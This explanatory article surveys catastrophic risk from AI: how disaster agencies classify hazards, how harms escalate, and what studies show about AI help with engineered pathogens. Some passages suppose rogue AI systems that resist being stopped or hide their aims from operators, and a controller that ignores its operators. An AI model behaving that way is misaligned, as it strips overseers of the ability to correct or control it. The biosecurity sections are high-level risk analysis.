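# Catastrophic risk from AI across misuse, accidents, conflict, surveillance and economic crashes

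## Why AI does not fit one category of hazard

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause or worsen a disaster that kills a great many people, or damages societies so badly that they recover slowly or never. Researchers discuss epidemics from engineered pathogens, cyberattacks on power grids, wars that start or spread through automated decisions, governments that watch whole populations, financial crashes, and AI systems that their operators can no longer control. Each of these is a channel, meaning a route from an AI capability or failure to large-scale harm. Disaster planners usually sort hazards by field, such as geological, biological or technological, and AI is hard to place in any such scheme.

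Planners also divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people and assets a hazard can reach, and vulnerability means the conditions that make them more easily harmed. Risk is the prospect of loss when all three are present. When a river floods, the flood is the hazard, and the houses on the flood plain are exposed to it. They are vulnerable if their walls are mud brick and nobody can warn the families inside. The same flood in an empty valley carries almost no risk, and a town can reduce its risk a good deal without changing the river. Similarly, a hospital that can still run on paper has less to lose from a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious code.

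### The UN survey of escalating hazards

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) applied these definitions to worst cases to find out which hazards could grow into a worldwide catastrophe and what traits they share. The briefing note came from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the International Science Council, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the UK and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Switzerland, which paid for the survey.

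They started from the Hazard Information Profiles, a list of 302 hazards with a short scientific description of each, which runs from hail and measles to dam failure and civil unrest. The team sent a survey to specialists in all eight types of hazard on the list, asking which entries could escalate and how. They used 254 responses, dropped every hazard with fewer than five answers, and kept the ten with the highest agreement. Agreement here is just the share of yes answers. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%; for flash floods 38 said yes and 39 said no, which gives 49%. Besides armed conflict, the ten were:

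- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- environmental degradation from conflict

AI was not on the list of 302 hazards, but respondents raised it themselves, along with climate change, as missing. Stauffer and colleagues then described AI as a primarily technological hazard that can produce biological hazards, such as engineered pathogens, and social ones, such as conflict, surveillance systems and economic crashes.

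So nobody in the survey rated AI, and it has no agreement score to compare with the 100% for war. The team also did not report how many respondents mentioned it. The survey did not measure whether AI crosses categories. That claim rests on those suggestions and on the literature the team reviewed, though it is plausible and fairly easy to defend on other grounds.

Even for the top ten hazards, the scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Each score is the share of yes answers, which does not measure how probable an escalation is, and a hazard could reach 100% with only five answers. It is also odd that the top ten includes harmful algal blooms but not asteroids, although near-Earth objects were on the list and Stauffer and colleagues give an asteroid impact as an example of an event that could directly cause human extinction.

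### Why the hazard list has no entry for AI

The UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) leaves out AI because of its criteria for listing hazards. It uses a definition of hazard that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2017, which covers human activities as well as natural events. To keep the list from becoming endless, it includes a hazard only if it could affect a community, has a measurable extent in space and time, and can be acted on both before and after it occurs. It excludes complex human activities that do not lead to a single hazard or a small set of them, as well as underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change. AI falls under the first exclusion and arguably the second. It also lacks a measurable extent, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no place or date in any useful sense, as an earthquake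 does.

Stauffer and colleagues had suggested that the next revision take up the missing items. That revision appeared in 2025 and has 281 hazards, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), though a preliminary text from May of that year has 282. The revisers kept three of the eight cyber profiles (malware, data breaches and cyberbullying) and replaced the other five with four new ones: advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. Internet-connected devices, one of the ten escalating hazards of 2023, no longer have a separate entry.

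The revised list has no profile for AI. The annex to the preliminary text, which matches old entries to new ones, has no entry for AI under technological or societal hazards. Armed conflict and financial shock have profiles, but surveillance does not. The additions include tunnel failure and space debris, and the new numbering leaves room for more, so a later revision could add AI. A single AI profile would probably be too broad to help planners much, as would a single profile for chemistry. The list has separate entries for ammonia, lead and mercury.

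### Creating, changing and amplifying hazards

Stauffer and colleagues group AI with climate change as a process that can "create, modify or amplify" other hazards. They don't define the three verbs, but each can have a distinct meaning.

AI creates a hazard when no similar harm would exist without it. The clearest candidate is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not choose and resists attempts to stop it.

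AI can change an existing hazard by giving it new properties. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) worry that in automated warfare, an accident could escalate before any human has time to intervene. Another example would be a pathogen that someone has redesigned with AI's help to spread more easily.

Amplifying is the most familiar of the three, since AI only makes an existing hazard more likely or larger. If AI helps more people make a known pathogen, for example, the pathogen is the same but there are more possible attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several AI companies could not rule out through testing that models they released in 2025 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that they added safeguards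 to those models. This is a weak finding because it does not measure any help the models gave. It is still a shift from mid-2024, when *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, held that AI systems at the time did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least not in an obvious way.

AI can also affect exposure and vulnerability. A bank that hands its fraud checks to an AI service becomes exposed to that service's failures. CNAS points out that AI tools can degrade public information and so weaken a state's ability to cope with a crisis with another cause.

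AI can do all of this because it is general-purpose, meaning that people use it across many sectors for many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues list code, photorealistic images and expert-level answers in mathematics and science among the things that leading systems now produce. A dam can fail in a limited number of ways, and engineers know most of them. A model with that range of skills can be used in a laboratory, a trading firm and a military headquarters, and its faults and misuse can cause the kinds of harm that were already possible in each.

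Even a narrow AI system can move from one category of hazard to another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and had it look for toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. A general-purpose model can be repurposed in many more ways, and its developer cannot list them in advance.

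### Separating causes from harms

The usual list of AI dangers mixes causes (misuse and accidents) with kinds of harm (conflict, surveillance and economic crashes). Each of these harms can have more than one cause. Treating "misuse" and "surveillance" as separate dangers can count the same case twice, since a police state that uses AI to watch its citizens is an example of both.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) uses two schemes to classify AI risks because a single one did not work. It draws on existing classifications, 65 of them by March 2025, from which the team extracted 1,612 risks. Some of these classifications sorted risks by cause and others by hazard or harm, and the team could not merge the two kinds. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment.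 The second sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm.

By their counts, the earlier work was also patchy, with documents covering 8 of the 24 subdomains on average and none covering all of them. The risks were 34% intentional and 35% unintentional, and the original documents did not make the intention clear for the other 31%. Loose writing probably explains some of these unclear cases. But some harms are hard to classify by intention because many actors each intend their own small step and nobody intends the result. Such harms need their own category of cause, usually called structural risk, which means harm from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single culprit or fault.

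Crossing three causes with five kinds of harm gives the following grid. The entries are illustrations and do not record actual events.

| Kind of harm | Intended (misuse) | Accidental | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | A terrorist group makes a pathogen with AI help | An AI system for disease monitoring misses a new outbreak | Many laboratories hold a risky model back, and the least cautious one publishes it |
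| Infrastructure | A state uses AI to attack a rival's power grid | An AI controller shuts down a grid and ignores its operators | Most utilities come to rely on one model, and a single flaw stops them all |
| War | A government launches an attack with autonomous weapons | A warning system mistakes a harmless signal for a missile | Rival armies automate their decisions for fear of being slower, and a skirmish outruns both |
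| Surveillance and repression | A regime tracks and arrests its opponents | A faulty face-matching system marks thousands of innocent people as suspects | Agencies and firms each collect a little more data, and a later government inherits the whole |
| Economic | A group uses AI to manipulate a market | A trading program malfunctions and sells without limit | Many firms' trading programs react alike and sell together |

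The accidental cell for surveillance is the weakest. A faulty system can wreck many lives, but a mistake alone seems unlikely to produce lasting, large-scale repression, because at some point people in power have to want it. The cells also overlap. If a careless company lets someone steal a dangerous model and the thief uses it to attack, both an accident and misuse contributed to the harm.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the same risks into four sources. They class malicious use as intentional. The "AI race", in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, is structural. Organisational failures, such as leaks and a poor safety culture, are accidental. They class the fourth source, "rogue AIs", as internal because the risk comes from the system's own goals. In the grid, rogue AI belongs in the accidental column because nobody intended it.

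"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" treats rogue AI separately from organizational accidents, and there is a fair case for doing so. A better safety culture may prevent a leak, but dealing with a system that hides its aims from its operators requires technical research that is not yet finished. The drawback of this scheme is that it discusses each harm mainly under one source, with surveillance under malicious use and automated warfare under the AI race, so a reader could conclude that each harm has only one cause.

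The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match the intended and accidental columns, with loss of control under malfunctions. The third is close to the structural column but not identical. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog, describes systemic risks as broader societal harms, which identifies them by the harm and its reach. The two chapters under that heading cover labour markets and human autonomy. No chapter has war, surveillance or financial crashes as its subject. Bengio and colleagues chose to cover only general-purpose AI and risks that emerge at the frontier of its capabilities, so the lack of chapters on those three dangers is not evidence that they are small.

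There is no single correct way to classify AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares about a dozen schemes and calls their categories "fairly subjective". *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) advises developers not to rely on any one scheme, because each will most likely miss something.

### How large a catastrophe is

Stauffer and colleagues define a global catastrophe as a widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control. It could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but recovery remains possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society. Hendrycks and colleagues also include a permanent dystopia, in which people survive but never regain their freedom.

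Stauffer and colleagues concede that the 10% figure, which researchers in the field use as shorthand for scale, is arbitrary. Some of those researchers prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food within years or decades, to identify disasters without historical precedent. Even 25% may not exclude the Black Death, which Hendrycks and colleagues say killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today. Their estimate is on the high end, but a much lower one would still pass 10%.

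Stauffer and colleagues put the death toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, around 0.1% of humanity, and conclude that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. In a world of eight billion people, the deaths of 10% of the population would mean 800 million deaths, about 130 times the low estimate for COVID-19 and 40 times the high one.

Critics object that the definition sets no time limit, so 800 million deaths would count the same whether they occurred over a month or a century. They also object that it neglects social and ecological damage, which may build up slowly and determine whether a later shock becomes a catastrophe. The definition is also hard to apply to AI because a death count measures the harm from pandemics and nuclear war reasonably well, but is a poor measure of the harm from financial collapse and an even poorer one for surveillance.

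CNAS grades crises by how well states can respond rather than by the number of deaths. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, which at first fails or is too slow, and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state. On this scale a financial meltdown can be a catastrophe, and COVID-19 presumably was one, although it fell far short of the 10% threshold. The drawback is that the label depends partly on a government's competence, so the same epidemic could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in its neighbour. The scale also doesn't resolve how to classify surveillance. A worldwide police state might kill relatively few people and overwhelm no government, since governments would be running it, but Hendrycks and colleagues would still call it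 existential if it could never be undone.

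## How a local harm grows into a catastrophe

Most disasters stay local. A flash flood may wreck one valley, but people in the next valley can send help. A local harm escalates into a regional or global one only if it can spread and the response is too weak or too late to stop it. The damage becomes permanent only if recovery also fails.

### Ten traits of escalating hazards

Stauffer and colleagues list ten traits common among hazards that could escalate. For each trait, they give an example and a past event in which governments failed in a related way. They don't group the traits, but sorting them by the part they play in an escalation makes them easier to use.

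| Part in an escalation | Trait | Example | Past event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes harm grow | Exponential growth and self-propagation | Pandemics | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–2016 |
| Makes harm grow | Global reach | Climate change | COVID-19 |
| Makes harm grow | Rapid cascading effects across sectors | Large volcanic eruptions | Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 |
| Defeats the response | Overwhelms response and recovery | Collapse of energy or transport networks | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
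| Defeats the response | Erodes trust and cooperation | Attacks on internet-connected devices | Cold War |
| Defeats the response | Uncertainty and complexity | AI | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Defeats the response | Responsibility shared between governments | Climate change | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Makes harm permanent | Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | International armed conflict | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
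| Describes the origin | Technological origins | Nuclear weapons | H5N1 bird flu research, 2011 |
| Describes the origin | New, and a product of development | Engineered pandemics | Chernobyl, 1986 |

None of these events was a global catastrophe, and the bird flu entry was not a disaster. Two research groups made strains of H5N1 that spread more easily among mammals, and people then argued about what an accidental release or misuse might do.

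This sorting is rough. The ability to overwhelm response also covers recovery, so it could belong to two groups. The two traits about origin don't make a harm grow. A bridge collapse, for example, is technological in origin but doesn't spread. These traits matter mainly because regulators have little experience with a new technology. Only one trait in ten is chiefly about permanence, which is odd for a briefing note about existential catastrophe.

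A bigger weakness is that Stauffer and colleagues inferred the traits from hazards already singled out for their potential to escalate, without checking how many of the other hazards have the same traits. The top ten includes volcanic gases, which do not multiply at all, but not measles, which multiplies from person to person about as well as anything does. So the list of traits cannot show which ones lead a hazard to escalate, or how many of them it needs. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a hazard.

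### When each event causes more events

Self-propagation can be modelled simply using R, the average number of further events that each event directly causes. An event might be an infection, a computer catching a worm, or a social media post. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) calls R the branching factor. The first event causes R events on average, and each of those causes R more, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on.

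If each event triggers R further events on average and R is below 1, the expected total, including the first event, is 1/(1 − R). *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* (2023) gives the same formula for the average size of a cluster in a random network. The expected total is 2 events at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Above 1, it grows without limit. At R = 1.3, each round is on average 30% larger than the last, so the number of new events per round grows about 190-fold in 20 rounds.

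A response therefore doesn't have to stop every event. At R = 1.3, preventing slightly more than 23% of onward events brings R below 1, and preventing a third of them from the start reduces the expected total to between seven and eight. Stauffer and colleagues call measures that slow or halt the growth of a disaster "circuit-breaker" actions. But a response that starts ten rounds late faces about 14 times as many new events per round.

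R is easy to underestimate when a harm crosses between systems. Suppose each power failure causes 0.5 further power failures on average, and each communications failure causes 0.5 further communications failures. An engineer who watches only one network expects a total of 2 failures, counting the first. If each failure also causes 0.3 failures in the other network, R is 0.8 and the expected total across both networks is 5. If each causes 0.6 in the other network, R is 1.1 and the chain can keep growing, although neither network could sustain it alone. *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) derives the rule for symmetrical cases like this one. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) gives an exact formula for any finite number of event types, using a matrix of averages in place of R.

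An average R below 1 is not always safe either. According to *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite $R_0$ below one* (2021), an outbreak can still grow exponentially if the rate of spread fluctuates. As a cruder example, suppose half of all outbreaks have an R of 0.5 and the other half 1.3. The average R is 0.9, but the outbreaks with an R of 1.3 tend to grow. Averaged over all outbreaks, the 20th round has about 95 new events, compared with about 0.1 if R were always 0.9.

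No chain of harm grows forever, because R, the average number of further events each event causes, falls as fewer potential victims remain or people change their behaviour. It is also unclear what R would mean for many AI failures. Epidemiologists can count infections, but a faulty model that gives the same bad advice to a thousand firms at once could count as one event or a thousand.

### Other routes to global scale

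A fault like that hardly spreads through a chain, because the harm reaches everyone in a single step. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) allow for this by sorting risks by how they reach global scale. A "large" risk, such as a big asteroid, is already global by the time anyone can first react to actual damage. A "leverage" risk grows in a few huge steps, often through a system that people designed to concentrate power or control. Their example is nuclear war, which a few individuals linked to a chain of command could trigger. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps, and the branching model fits only this type well.

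When a harm grows through leverage, there are few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step helps a great deal. A cascade usually leaves more chances, unless it is very fast, is hard to recognise or damages cooperation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise, for example, against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. They also suggest that automation will create larger systems with no human in the loop, which may create more opportunities for cascades.

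*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a scenario into the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure, and the reasons people did not prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, and dust from the impact spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to undermine the food supply. The spread is essential because a crop failure in one region would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

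Breaking up scenarios this way shows where one safeguard could help against several. An asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, so ways to produce food without sunlight would be useful after any of them. Avin and colleagues map eight scenarios, including weaponised AI. They also compare biological and digital replicators. Pathogens and computer worms both copy themselves, but pathogens travel through airports while worms travel through networks at the speed of digital communication.

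Failed prevention is the least developed part of the scheme. Avin and colleagues left it out of their main table because it would divide each scenario too finely. For instance, a pandemic that follows poor monitoring of animal disease involves different failures from one that follows a laboratory leak. The omission is unfortunate because governments can often fix these failures most directly.

### Barriers that fail together

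Four things have to happen for a failure to become a lasting catastrophe: a harm starts, it spreads, the response fails, and then recovery fails. If each happens one time in ten, independently of the others, the probability of all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that response and recovery rely on the same communications network. One time in ten the network goes down and both fail, and otherwise both hold. The probability that every barrier fails is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times higher than before, although each barrier is individually just as reliable. If the network goes down only 2% of the time, and the two barriers otherwise fail independently at the old rate, the probability is still about 3 in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but the risk can rise in the same way wherever safeguards share a weak point.

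Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI safeguards that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together, so the number of safeguards is weak evidence of safety. A company that has one copy of a model review another copy's work has probably gained less protection than it thinks. They also describe how damage can compound, as when a communications failure hampers the emergency teams who would repair it. A society that still has its equipment and experts can then be unable to get them where they are needed.

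Cotton-Barratt and colleagues group the barriers into three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience, which includes the ability to recover. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Each factor assumes that the earlier layers have already failed, so the formula is correct even when layers share a weakness. It is therefore a mistake to estimate e as if whatever defeated the response had left everything else intact.

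Halving any one factor halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending where a halving is cheapest. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and hard to reduce, so deflection and food security are better investments than a response after impact. For many other risks, returns diminish within each layer, so a big enough budget should cover all three. They acknowledge that this ignores interactions, such as pandemic traffic restrictions that might slow research on a treatment. Some conditions, such as a regional war that damages international cooperation, cannot cause extinction themselves but weaken every layer.

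Recovery may depend on the other layers more than it seems to. *No Place to Hide?* reviews where people would best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other disasters, and finds no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall, partly because it is isolated and self-sufficient in food. But even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation, which are among the first things a global catastrophe could destroy.

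### Heavy tails and small incidents

Harms that can spread vary enormously in size. They are heavy-tailed if rare extreme cases account for much of the expected loss. Heavy-tailed harms are often modeled with a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds size x is proportional to 1/x^α. The larger the exponent α, the more quickly events become rare as their size increases.

With an exponent of 1.5, events 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer, so they add only a tenth as much to the expected loss. With an exponent of 0.5, they are only 10 times rarer and add ten times as much. For any exponent below 1, the expected loss depends mostly on the largest possible event, so the average of past losses is a very poor guide to it. The value 0.5 comes from a standard result about branching chains with R at exactly 1, whose total sizes follow a power law with this exponent, so most are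 tiny and a few are huge.

This is why a record of small AI incidents cannot show how large the largest might be. If incident sizes follow a power law, a record of 100 incidents would be enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of 1.5, because at 0.5 about ten incidents would be more than 100 times the minimum size, and at 1.5 probably none would. It would not reliably distinguish 0.9 from 1.1, which lie on opposite sides of 1, the value below which the largest events dominate. For events a billion times the minimum size, the probabilities under those two exponents differ by a factor of about 60. The record also can't show that the same law holds at sizes nobody has seen.

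Branching chains have a worse version of this problem, because a chain with R above 1 can still die out by luck in its first few rounds. Suppose R is 1.05 and the number of further events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent chance events. About 91% of chains will then die out. A theorem in *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* implies that these chains are statistically identical to chains from a system with a lower R, about 0.95. Anyone who had seen only chains that died out would conclude that the system could not produce a runaway chain. The chance of ten chains in a row dying out is about 37%.

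*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and argues that neither observation nor controlled experiments can rule out some systemic risks. Its reasoning is that in a tightly connected world, one deviation eventually accounts for most of the total effect, so we should first establish whether a harm could be global. That seems right, but the same argument could be made against almost any widely connected technology. A short record is a good reason to look for a way that harm could spread, but it is not evidence that one exists. Small incidents are still worth studying because they show how often failures start and which barriers held.

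### From catastrophe to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step from an AI failure to human extinction. Anyone proposing such a path has to explain what starts the failure, which dependencies carry it further, why the barriers do not stop it, and why the survivors could not recover. In their example of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, the barriers are alignment (getting the system to respect its designers' aims), testing, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery. A misuse path can instead begin with a system that does exactly what its user asked.

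Evidence for an early step does little to support the later ones. For instance, models of interdependent networks show that failures can cascade, but a claim about a real power grid needs evidence about its connections and backups. Extinction is even harder to establish. People live in widely scattered places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, so even the collapse of global institutions would not explain how the last survivors died. A failure to recover by some date would not prove that recovery is impossible, either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, nuclear war and pandemics are dangerous enough to justify strong prevention, but it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

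Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability of extinction, and their framework can't rank the paths by likelihood. It still sets a demanding standard. For example, a test in which a model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work would provide evidence about how a harm starts, but not about any later step.

Some permanent losses might happen without a catastrophe. People could hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they had no realistic way to take them back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the slow kind of risk "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive", and describes how small disturbances can spread through connected systems and compound until the whole system changes. The chain of barriers fits this case poorly, because there may never be a moment when anyone notices that a problem has started and needs a response.

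## Engineered pathogens made with AI help

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing agent, such as a virus, that someone has built or deliberately altered. A single release of a contagious pathogen could kill a very large number of people, because those infected spread it to others and the outbreak grows as long as each case leads to more than one other. An attacker using bombs would need another bomb to kill people beyond the reach of the first.

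Natural diseases give an idea of how many people an engineered pathogen could kill. According to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the magazine Transformer, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed far more indigenous people than guns did, including an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520.

Contagion also makes a pathogen a bad weapon for most purposes. The disease would probably spread to the attacker's own country or followers, so a state that wants territory or a group that wants concessions has good reason not to use a pathogen. The people who might still use one want to kill indiscriminately. Such people are rare, and Transformer notes that they seldom have the necessary training and resources. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will supply the missing expertise.

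### States and terrorists before AI

States have come closest to weapons of this kind. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that continued for years after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

Terrorists have had little success with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It then turned to nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 2001, letters containing a pathogen killed five people in the United States. The pathogen did not spread from person to person. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the government's own biodefence programme, though some experts doubt this.

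The record is short and supports few firm conclusions. Serious attempts are rare, and lack of skill seems to have stopped at least one group that had the motive, a barrier AI might lower.

### From intent to release

To attack with an engineered pathogen, someone has to want to do it, work out a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen in a stable form, and release it. Most evidence of AI's help concerns planning. *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (Olvera) argues that chatbots can find obscure details and connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search, but that most later steps are physical.

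A chatbot can suggest which materials to order, but a supplier still has to ship them. The evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work is mixed. The public trials discussed below stop before large-scale production and release, so they don't test whether AI helps with those stages. There is also no public evidence of an AI agent taking on the whole project by itself, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states.

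Olvera also points out that if a plan needs seven steps to work and each has a 50% chance, the whole plan succeeds less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain only doubles that, to about 1.6%. This is a fair argument against alarm over any single capability, but the same arithmetic gives more reason for concern if AI helps a little with every step. Raising all seven steps from 50% to 70% brings the whole plan's chance of success to about 8%, roughly ten times the original. Real attackers can also repeat a failed step, which the calculation leaves out.

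The help AI gives probably differs a lot between attackers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. Insiders are a separate problem because they can bypass checks at their own laboratory. States may gain least relative to their already high capability, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when specialists with advanced facilities use it.

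### Chatbots and biological design tools

Two kinds of AI could help people engineer pathogens. General chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, and they can explain, plan and troubleshoot in plain language. Their main danger is that they may help more novices produce known threats. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new molecules or genomes. They may help experts make something worse than nature has produced.

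The clearest example of the second kind is the use of AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses. This is an advance, but it falls far short of designing a human pandemic. The researchers had to build and test the designs, and a virus that harms people would have to get past the immune system and spread between hosts.

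Chatbots and biological design tools are becoming less distinct. Bengio and colleagues note that developers are adding chat interfaces to design software, which lets less expert people use it, but there is little research on how much this helps novices. Design tools can also be fairly small, so a rule that covers only the largest AI models could miss some of those most relevant to engineered pathogens.

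### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The chatbots had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

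Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model virus construction, using a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed. With so few successes, chance could easily produce this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

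The narrower results somewhat favoured the AI group. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

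Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. For completing the whole core sequence of three tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32, with a similarly wide interval, compared with the 2.7 that multiplying 1.4 across the three tasks would give.

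The trial is decent evidence against an enormous effect from mid-2025 chatbots on untrained people, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because the participants did not have those models or the habits that people form after another year of use. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also left out things that would make a real attempt harder. The laboratory and materials were already there, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

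### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and can't easily write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and failing repeatedly. Students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to move a small amount of liquid accurately. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better text will give only limited help. The trial offers some support for this explanation, as both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

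Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial supports them too. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected the lack of a teacher to make this task hard.

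*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the chat transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. It examined a task that begins with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task. The original coding had 56 of them choosing correctly, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked hands-on skill. However, laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on step might therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

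The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice from the chatbots seems to have been part of the problem, and better models can remove that barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Tests of newer models

Tests on a computer show much larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices apparently made the results worse.

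The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, shows the same pattern. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%. Already in early 2025, one OpenAI model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

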